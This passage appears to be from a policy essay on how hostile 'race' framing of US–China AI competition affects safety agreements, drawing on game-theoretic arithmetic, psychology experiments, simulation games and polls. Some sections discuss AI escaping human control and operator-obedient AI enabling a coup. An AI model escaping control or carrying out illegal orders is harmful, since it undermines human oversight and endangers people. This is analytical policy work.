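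Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, similarly calls Amodei's "grave danger" claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter an attack. But he asks which abilities a country would have to lead in, by how much, and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too.

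Supporters can answer that self-improving AI might turn a small lead into a huge one. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war applies most strongly in that case. If American AI were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres first. They see three ways to avoid that risk:

- China might not realise how important the technology is, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
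- The United States might hide its project, but that would be very hard with something so large.
- China might hold off because it thought it could win, but a race that close would leave no healthy lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem for the leading country. If China can steal American research, the lead disappears, and if China can't, it has more reason to use force.

This is a good objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, but it assumes that leaders would see the danger clearly and act on it. Rendall and colleagues think politicians may instead dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They expect the risk of war to grow if one country's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

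Some people who take the second premise seriously want deterrence rather than a race. One of them is Alexandr Wang, whose advertisement said that America must win the AI war. In 2025 he wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt proposing that states threaten to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time for safety work, but they worry that if sabotage stopped working, the only threat left would be missiles.

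### Whether the winner would control it

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) of the research group AI Impacts disputes the inference from "everyone is racing" to "we should race". Grace imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the other cities' hurry shows only that they believe the horses contain treasure.

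Grace thinks this matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and giving up on persuading their rivals to stop. Both justifications assume that going fast is in each side's interest. If it isn't, a rival who is racing is making a mistake, and it may be possible to talk them out of it.

The comparison doesn't establish how likely the horse is to contain soldiers. The horse also differs from AI in an important way, because soldiers in a neighbour's horse attack the neighbour first, whereas an AI that escapes human control in China could harm Americans as badly as Chinese people. So a cautious country can't protect itself merely by choosing not to build such an AI. Supporters of racing can use this to argue that the most careful developer should build it first, and critics can use it to argue for an agreement covering everyone.

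Whether the winner would be careful depends partly on how it won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if the developer won't stop when a model fails one. Aschenbrenner's lead would help only if the leading country was willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

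The main objection to the third premise is that a winner that kept control of its AI could still stop being democratic. This objection doesn't depend on thinking well of China. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would. The AI would give a great deal of power to the few people in charge of it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services. It would also make a coup much easier, because an AI built to obey its operators might carry out illegal orders that soldiers could refuse.

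Aschenbrenner's answer was to trust the "wisdom of the Framers", the men who wrote the American constitution. That trust has some basis, because the United States begins with more checks on its leaders than China has. But the Framers were dividing power among people who needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a leader with a sufficiently capable AI might not need either.

### How bad the rival would have to be

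Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which racing looks sensible even to a state that knows the danger. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It prefers the 10% risk and goes ahead, largely because it considers Chinese control exactly as bad as human extinction.

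Suppose, for illustration, that our side's safe success is worth 1, the rival's is worth *v*, and a disaster is worth 0. (On the enmity scale, *v* is 1 minus enmity.) If we race, we have an 80% chance of winning, and whoever wins has a 60% chance of building the AI safely. If both sides sign an agreement and keep it, each has a 50% chance of getting there first, and the chance of safety rises to 90%.

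Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*), and the agreement is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*). If *v* is 0.2, the agreement is better, by 0.54 to 0.50. If *v* is 0, racing is better, by 0.48 to 0.45. The two are equal when *v* is about 0.09. So we should sign even if we think the rival's success would be far worse than our own, unless we think it would be almost as bad as a disaster.

But the rival might cheat. Suppose a cheating rival always wins, with a 60% chance of safety, so the agreement is worth only 0.6*v* to us in that case. The last column shows how likely cheating can be before racing becomes the better choice.

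| Value of the rival's success (*v*) | Racing | Agreement, if both sides keep it | Highest chance of cheating we can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | About 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 36% |

A low *v* therefore makes the agreement harder to accept, because the rival's fair victories look worse and being cheated does much more harm. At *v* = 0.5, we could sign even with a one-in-three chance of being cheated, but at *v* = 0.2 inspectors would have to be very good.

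Mistakes about the rival can lead to the wrong choice in either direction. Suppose *v* is really 0.2 and the rival would keep its word, but our leaders have persuaded themselves that *v* is 0. They race and get 0.50, when signing would have given them 0.54. Now suppose *v* is still 0.2, but there is a 20% chance of cheating and our leaders think *v* is 0.5. They sign, expecting 0.60, but the agreement is worth only about 0.46, so they would have done better to race. They lose slightly more by thinking too well of the rival than they did by exaggerating how bad it was.

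The other numbers also affect the choice. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead can improve safety, and this raises our chance of building the AI safely in a race from 60% to 70%, racing is better whenever *v* is below one third. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a race would damage democracy at home, winning is worth less than 1. If it is worth about 6% less, an agreement that both sides keep is better even when *v* is 0. People who agree completely about the Chinese government could therefore still disagree about racing.

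### When the hostile description is accurate

Some hostile descriptions of a rival are true, though critics of good-versus-bad framing sometimes write as if hostility alone discredited a story. China has no competitive national elections and its government censors its critics, and anyone estimating *v* should take that into account. Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule "reasonable", because superintelligence could give a government enormous powers of coercion and manipulation. A dictatorship with those powers might never fall, so past dictatorships may be a poor guide to how bad one would be.

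Calling the two governments equal is also a framing, and it can be just as misleading. It sets *v* at 1. In the example, a country that believed this would never regret signing, however likely its rival was to cheat, because it wouldn't mind losing. Phrases such as "all humanity loses", which Rendall and colleagues use in their conclusion, have a milder version of this problem. They are accurate about an AI that escapes human control, but they leave out the cases where the AI stays under control and it matters a great deal who controls it.

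A government can be much worse than its rival without its victory being nearly as bad as an AI disaster. People who argue for racing often go from saying that the government is worse to saying that its victory would be that bad. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation, as Transformer reports. To defend that claim, he would need to show that Chinese dominance would be about as bad as anything else AI might cause, including human extinction. A list of Beijing's abuses doesn't show that, although an argument that the abuses would be worldwide and permanent might come close.

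People have disagreed about this kind of comparison before. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which puts *v* above 0 even for a Nazi victory. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a *v* below 0 for a Soviet victory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI.

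A country whose *v* is below 0 should prefer the rival's AI to be unsafe and has no reason to share its own safety research. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research because "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control" of superintelligence, but this is true only of states that think defeat is better than disaster.

An accurate description can also do harm if it makes an agreement harder to reach. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter about Amodei's September essay, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger", "even if Amodei's assessment is right". He suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose. He gives no evidence about how Chinese officials reacted.

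His advice also has a drawback. Voters who hear only about shared dangers may not see why an agreement needs strict inspections, and at *v* = 0.2 the agreement in the example fails if the chance of cheating is much above 9%. A government could try to avoid both problems by speaking politely about its rival in public while insisting on inspections in the treaty. That would work only if the public accepted an agreement with a government it distrusts and the rival did not take the demand for inspections as another insult.

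## Laboratory experiments on group labels, game names and races

People will sort others into sides for almost no reason. In 1971, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published experiments on schoolboys aged 14 and 15 in Bristol. In one, each boy looked at pairs of abstract paintings and said which he preferred. The experimenters then told him he was in the group that liked Paul Klee or the group that liked Wassily Kandinsky, although they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys he knew only by number and group, and he never gave any to himself. Most favoured their own group, and many gave it fewer points than they could have to keep it ahead of the other group.

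It's less clear that the label alone does this. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* points out that most experiments on the subject make group members' outcomes depend on each other, which gives them a practical reason to favour each other. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group by a modest 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen decision about an outsider about 59% of the time.

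The gap was only 0.19 in games where one person divides money and the other has no say, compared with 0.42 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's result depends on the other's choice. It was also larger when both players knew that they shared a group than when only one of them did. Some of the favouritism probably comes from expecting insiders to cooperate in return, because simply liking insiders more shouldn't depend much on whether they know about the connection. Balliet and colleagues also concluded that the gap came more from generosity to insiders than from punishing outsiders.

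Favouritism towards one's own group is common around the world, but a shared nationality or workplace doesn't reliably produce it. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* reports favouritism in every country studied, with people's odds of making a generous choice more than four times higher when the other person was a member of their own group. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* includes a reanalysis of data on 18,411 people in 42 societies, in which 48% cooperated more with people from their own nation, 32% cooperated more with foreigners and strangers, and the rest made no distinction. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, a study of people in a real mentoring programme, 68% treated their own centre and another centre alike, and the others split evenly between favouring and disfavouring their own.

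### Love on our side, hatred on theirs

People in a conflict explain the same behaviour differently depending on which side does it. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans, only 19% of whom leaned Republican, why a party gets into conflict with its opponent. Some rated their own party's motives and others rated the opposing party's, on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants thought their own party acted more from love of its members (4.47) than from hatred of the other party (3.63), but that the opposing party acted more from hatred (4.56) than from love (3.53).

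They then surveyed 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians in person. Both groups answered questions about why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The figures below are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Who is rating whom | Love of their own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis rating Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
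| Palestinians rating Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians rating Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Israelis rating Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |

Israelis' estimate of Palestinian hatred (3.27) was almost the same as the Palestinians' own (3.29), but Israelis underestimated the Palestinians' love for their own people. Palestinians saw far more hatred in Israelis than Israelis saw in themselves. People may flatter themselves in surveys, so a gap between the two ratings doesn't prove that the outsider is wrong. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people answer, and don't claim that every answer is a mistake. But an accurate description of an enemy's hostility can still leave out its fear for its own people, which is the part a negotiator could address.

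The evidence that these beliefs make people less willing to negotiate is weaker than the title suggests. In a survey of another 498 Israelis, those who saw Palestinians as driven more by hatred were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness. The correlation with being willing to vote for a peace deal was −0.15. Opposing negotiation might also lead people to believe that the other side is full of hate.

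In the last of the five studies, an experiment, Waytz and colleagues offered some of their 331 American participants money for rating the opposing party's motives accurately. Participants who weren't offered money rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who were offered money rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, reversing the usual pattern. They were also a little more optimistic about reaching agreement. They were slightly more willing to negotiate too, but that difference could easily have been chance. The offer of a small payment therefore changed what people said about their opponents much more than it changed their willingness to negotiate. Some participants may also have guessed which answer the researchers would count as accurate.

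Feeling threatened may make the pattern worse. Hughes and Stewart (2025, *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*) found that Americans who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more harshly, but didn't rate their own party's any differently. This fits the idea that a frightening story about a rival damages the rival's image without making people prouder of their own side. But Hughes and Stewart only measured how threatened people felt and didn't try to frighten them, so their study doesn't test the effect of such a story.

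### Bargaining with the other side

Governments and companies negotiate as groups, and groups tend to compete more than individuals do. Chester Insko and John Schopler found this in many experiments where either two individuals or two small groups played games like the prisoner's dilemma. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 such comparisons, found the same general pattern, and attributed it to greater fear and greed. A group expects another group to compete, and its members can encourage each other to go after the bigger prize. Fear changes beliefs about the other side, and greed changes the value of winning. A hostile story could affect a race in these same two ways, but both effects are already present between groups without one.

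People also judge a proposal partly by who made it, and valuing it less because it came from the opposing side is called reactive devaluation. In 1986, the psychologists Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. The share who thought the plan was even-handed or good for the United States was 90% when the researchers attributed it to President Reagan, 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

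In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) similarly found that Israeli Jews liked a real Israeli peace plan less when they believed Palestinians had written it.

This reaction is sometimes reasonable. A pedestrian who knows nothing about missiles can reasonably suspect that Gorbachev wouldn't offer a deal that was bad for the Soviet Union. But it is a mistake to assume that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for one's own, which is true only if the contest is zero-sum. The proposal kept most of its support when it was attributed to neutral policy analysts instead of Reagan, which suggests that having a neutral party propose a deal could help.

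Compromise gets harder still when people see a disagreement as moral. Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005), in *Moral Conviction*, found that people with a strong moral conviction about an issue wanted more distance from people who disagreed. Groups with mixed views on such issues were less friendly and had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling the dispute. Ryan (2017), in *No Compromise*, found that Americans who held their political views as moral convictions were more opposed to compromise, more inclined to punish politicians who compromised, and more willing to give up money for their position.

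These results fit the worry that calling a rival evil will make a safety agreement look like a betrayal. However, the researchers mostly compared people who already held moral convictions with people who didn't. They didn't test whether a politician can turn a dispute about computer chips into a moral one by describing it in moral terms.

### Harming a rival and refusing to help one

In many conflicts, the same action helps your side and hurts the other, so it's hard to tell whether people want to help their own side or hurt the other. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game to separate these motives. Each player belonged to a small group and could keep some money or pay it into a pool. The ordinary version had one pool, which benefited the player's own group and took money from the other group. The new version added a second pool that benefited the player's own group just as much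 but didn't affect the other group.

In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) found that contributions to the harmful pool were about 30% in the ordinary version of the game, where this was the only way to help one's own side, and about 6% in a new version that added a harmless way to help. Most of what looked like aggression was therefore people helping their own side. This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that sorting people into sides is enough to make them hostile.

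The groups in that experiment were artificial and had no reason to dislike each other, so Weisel and Böhm repeated it online with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan joined two others who supported the same club, and they played against three fans of their own club, of an ordinary opponent or of a bitter rival. Each could keep €40 or contribute it, and six people chosen at random were paid according to their decisions. This time, 23% chose to harm the other group when they could have helped their own without doing so. But fans were no more likely to do this to a bitter rival than to fellow supporters of their own club.

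Weisel and Böhm also designed a friendlier version, in which one pool helped both groups and the other helped only the player's own group. Helping the other group cost nothing extra. Rivalry now made a big difference, and 60% of players facing a bitter rival chose not to help the rival group.

They then ran the same games with 1,550 German students who supported one of four mainstream parties. Some faced supporters of the NPD, a far-right party that the students saw as morally opposed to their own. When these students could help their own group with or without harming the NPD supporters, about half of those who contributed chose to harm them. When they could help their own group with or without also helping the NPD supporters, 85% of those who contributed chose not to help them.

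So moral opposition did make people more hostile, most clearly by making them unwilling to help the other side. In AI, the nearest equivalent to such help is probably sharing safety research with a rival, which a country could do while giving up little. The comparison isn't exact, because the students got nothing back for helping the NPD supporters, whereas a country that helps its rival avoid an AI disaster also protects itself. The students also weren't reacting to a speech that portrayed an ordinary party as wicked. They may have had good reasons not to help, since someone who thinks the NPD is dangerous might not want its supporters to have more money.

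The refusal may not be fixed. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, a follow-up using similar games, reports that giving people a chance to help the other group made them less inclined to harm it.

### What a name alone does

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) tested whether a game's name affects how people play it. They asked advisers in Stanford University dormitories to name students who were especially likely to cooperate or to act selfishly. Those students then played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenter called it the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others, but the rules and payoffs were the same.

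About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. Students whom the advisers expected to be selfish cooperated about as often as those they expected to be cooperative. The researchers found a similar pattern among Israeli trainee pilots, using Hebrew names for the game and predictions by the trainees' instructors.

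The word "community" could increase cooperation by making people want to cooperate, or by making them expect the other player to. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these explanations in *Social Framing Effects*. They first confirmed that people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". Then they changed the rules so that only one of the two players controlled her own move. If the name changed what people wanted, it should still have affected that player, but the difference between the two names disappeared. It also disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move before responding.

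The name therefore seems to work mainly by changing players' beliefs about what the other player will do. Many people are willing to cooperate if the other player will, so for them even a prisoner's dilemma is more like an assurance game. They use the name as a clue when they can't see what the other player is doing, and no longer need it when they can see or when the other player has no choice to make.

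If this also holds between rivals with a long history, hostile language should matter most when each side knows little about what the other is doing. Reliable inspections would then both catch cheating and reduce the harm from hostile language. But neither "Wall Street" nor "Stock Market" describes the other player as evil, and two strangers in a laboratory have no past quarrels. A moral story about a real enemy might also change what people want, as the German students' treatment of the NPD suggests.

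### Shared goals as a remedy

The best-known attempt to make two hostile groups cooperate took place at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in 1954. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought in 22 boys aged about 11 who didn't know each other. They kept the boys in two separate groups for about a week, then had the groups compete in a tournament for prizes. The groups traded insults, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

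Bringing the groups together for meals and films didn't help much, so the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, and later a truck meant to fetch food wouldn't start, so the boys pulled it with a rope. After several of these tasks, the two groups were much friendlier, and most of the boys chose to go home on the same bus.

Sherif concluded that groups stop being hostile when they need each other to reach a goal they both want. People who hope that fear of an AI disaster will bring the United States and China together rely on the same idea.

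Later critics have given good reasons to be careful with the study. Michael Billig argued in the 1970s that the adults at the camp were a third group, which had all the power and had set the two groups of boys against each other. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry used Sherif's archives to describe an earlier attempt in upstate New York in 1953. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them, and when the staff played tricks to start a fight, the boys worked out who was responsible. Sherif abandoned that study. Perry also argues that the staff at Robbers Cave encouraged the fighting more than the published account admits.

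This criticism badly weakens the claim that competition naturally turns boys into enemies, because the first set of boys resisted even when adults were provoking them. It also makes the recovery less impressive, since the adults who ended the conflict had also created it. With only one pair of groups and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the shared tasks rather than from the end of the tournament.

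The tasks were also easier than an AI agreement would be. Everyone could see who was pulling on the rope, and pulling harder didn't give either group an advantage over the other. In AI, a side that skips its share of the safety work may get ahead, and its rival may not find out until later.

### An experimental AI race

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) came closer to the situation in the mathematical models. Han also worked on the evolutionary model in which simulated developers drift into unsafe behaviour without any hostility. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company for "technological supremacy".

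In every round, both players chose to be safe or unsafe. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more straight away:

| Payoff in each round (first player, second player) | Second player is safe | Second player is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First player is safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **First player is unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

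Participants chose the unsafe move 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. In a version that the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose it 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for factors such as age and nationality. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the researchers ran the three versions at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version. A second prediction, that people who like gambling would make more unsafe moves, also failed.

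The payoffs may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe. These are the other player's average winnings:

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single unsafe move is enough to win by half a step, and even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move adds only a 10% chance of a setback. So the risk deters reckless play but hardly discourages a player from edging ahead. If both players see this, neither can stay at one step per round without risking a loss. A rule that gives everything to whoever is slightly ahead can therefore keep people cutting corners even when they know it is dangerous.

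After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent would raise an even chance of being unsafe in the next round to about 70%. This is what one would expect if people take care only as long as the other side does. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the link with the opponent's last move was weaker and just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

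The result in the title, about falling behind, is less certain. When both players had just made safe moves, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. In a simpler analysis, being ahead was also weakly associated with more unsafe moves. The rules also give players who are behind a special reason to gamble, since a setback can only happen to someone who wins or ties, whereas an AI disaster could hurt the losers as well.

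The experiment therefore gives only slight support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a laggard will gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits and caution against reading the patterns as cause and effect.

Participants in the experiment had no reason to dislike each other, but they still chose the unsafe option more than half the time when the prize went to whoever was ahead. The experiment did not test good-versus-bad framing, because every participant read the same instructions apart from the risk figure, and nothing in them described the other company as good or bad. It did not test race framing either, because everyone was in a race for supremacy. To find out whether a moral story makes people more likely to choose the unsafe option, researchers could keep the same payoffs and tell some participants that their competitor is a company from a friendly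 democracy and others that it works for a dictatorship.

Even then, the participants wouldn't be governments. Students and online volunteers play for a few pounds and finish in about twenty minutes, whereas officials have advisers and intelligence reports, and face consequences for mistakes. Those differences could make officials more careful. But officials also act in groups, remember old disputes, and answer to voters who may see compromise as weakness, all of which could make them more hostile than two strangers playing online.

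### AI races in role-play

Role-playing games put people in a position more like an official's, but researchers have much less control over them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. In a typical session, 8 to 12 people divided into four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and AI research to pursue, and they could keep some of the research secret. At least 39 of the sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to.

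The players usually formed national blocs. Those playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at the same table and planned together, although nobody had told them to and the rules made them separate teams. Those playing the American government spent the early turns trying to win over the American companies. When one bloc was about to build the most advanced kind of AI, the other often attacked to prevent it. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one of them usually cheated.

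Players acting as companies often talked about safety but neglected it when the race got close. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the winning team the option of delaying its AI because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Many of these players already worried about AI risk in real life, so knowing about the danger wasn't enough to make them wait.

However, these are the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game also pushed players towards some of these results, because each team had its own conditions for victory and the people running the game decided whether many of the players' actions succeeded. As in the online experiment, no comparison group played the same game with a different story about the two countries.

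The players also brought their own stories to the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. This suggests that a British or American player's portrayal of the Chinese government may reflect the player's view of China more than how China would act. These portrayals weren't always hostile, since the Chinese teams were generally more predictable than the American ones and did more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

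Running the game made the three of them more worried about war and more willing to accept China "winning", provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They came to think that a good outcome often depends on each side promising to leave the other's system of government alone. Each side could make that promise without thinking well of the other, and it would make losing less frightening, which is what lowers enmity in the models.

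## Surveys of how race messages affect the public

Participants in the laboratory races played against strangers with no stated nationality. Researchers can use surveys to ask about the real rivalry between the United States and China, and a survey experiment can test whether different messages about it change people's answers. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment on 2,000 American adults in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

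All the participants read that an "AI arms race" was beginning and that both countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. About a quarter of them read nothing else. Each of the others also read one of three short messages:

- **Staying ahead:** Some American military and technology leaders want the government to spend much more on AI so that the country stays ahead of China. A leaked memo by a security official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
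- **War risk:** Countries in a race may use military AI that they don't fully understand or control, which could lead to catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** This message has the same warning about accidents, but ends with Stephen Hawking, who says that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or could be used for the good of the world.

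Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that might make the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The averages below exclude people who answered "don't know".

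| Message | Agree with investing | Average score | Agree with cooperating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Staying ahead | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

The message about staying ahead of China didn't make people keener to invest. Those who read it scored slightly lower on average than people who read no message, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, and only on investment.

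Even that result is a little odd, because the common-humanity message contains the same warning about accidents and had almost no effect on investment. Perhaps Musk's line about a world war explains the result. It could also be chance, since with three messages and two statements there were six ways for a difference to look significant.

### What the 27% measures

With the war-risk message, the share of respondents who agreed with military investment fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. Zhang and Dafoe write that the message reduced agreement by 27%, but this does not mean that a quarter of the supporters changed their minds.

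They don't define the 27%, but it is very probably the relative fall in the average score. If everyone who said "don't know" is given the average score of the whole sample, the average is 0.613 with no message and 0.446 after the war-risk message, which is 27% lower. This is a shift of 0.17 on a scale from −2 to 2. A percentage describes this poorly, because zero on this scale only means neutral. If the average had started at 0.1, the same shift would have been a fall of over 160%. In their own summary, Zhang and Dafoe write that the message "slightly decreases" support, which is a better description.

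The more interesting number may be the correlation between the two ratings, which was −0.05. If people saw investing and cooperating as opposites, it would be close to −1. Instead, knowing that someone wanted to spend more on military AI told you almost nothing about whether they wanted to cooperate with China. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives the correlation for each group. It was −0.12 among people who had read about the risk of war, and between −0.01 and −0.06 in the other groups, so the warning may have led a few more people to see a conflict between the two policies. (Zhang and Dafoe also report that 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured more military investment too. That looks too low, given that almost half of all participants favoured investment and the two answers were nearly unrelated.)

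The experiment is weaker evidence about good-versus-bad framing than it might seem, because the message about staying ahead did not mention how China's government treats people or what it would do if it won. Even the people who got no message had just read about an arms race. The experiment therefore tested how people who have already heard about a race respond to one more argument about it, and did not compare race framing with its absence.

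Zhang and Dafoe also planned to survey people in China. No one seems to have published a newer randomized test of race or enemy messages on a national sample in either country. Most of the other evidence comes from ordinary polls, which can't isolate the effect of a message but show how much answers depend on the question.

### How the question shapes the answer

In spring 2025, researchers asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

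Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* describes a similar question put to 3,488 adults in June 2026, with answers in words instead of numbers. Only 43% said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the United States to lead, and another 34% said "somewhat" important, for a total of 77%. RAND's 72% probably includes many people who would have told Pew "somewhat", since a 6 out of 10 is a fairly mild answer, so Pew's 43% doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had lost interest.

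Neither question mentions what people might have to give up to lead. When a question does, they look much less eager to race. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might let China take the lead. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll of 1,001 voters in December 2025, eight in ten chose a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

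The Fox result is less impressive than it looks. Few people will reject an option called "careful", and anyone who thought the country could be careful and stay ahead had to choose it. The Change Research question is a better test because it gives caution a downside, though the possible loss of the country's lead is still a rather vague one.

Other wording draws more hawkish answers. America's New Majority Project asked Americans which was the greater risk to their safety, the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI or rapid AI development at home. More picked the Chinese Communist Party. The project concluded that this threat "can soften support for restrictions", although people who wanted rapid development were still a minority. This question comes closest of all these to a good-versus-bad story, because it names the ruling party rather than the country and presents its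 success as a danger.

Poll sponsors also have reasons to choose some questions over others. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members could lose work to AI. The poll found more support for guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology. This agrees with the independent polls, but the campaign would have been less likely to publicise the opposite result.

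### Wanting to lead and to slow down

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI but also want AI development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, found that most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but people generally preferred slower development. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

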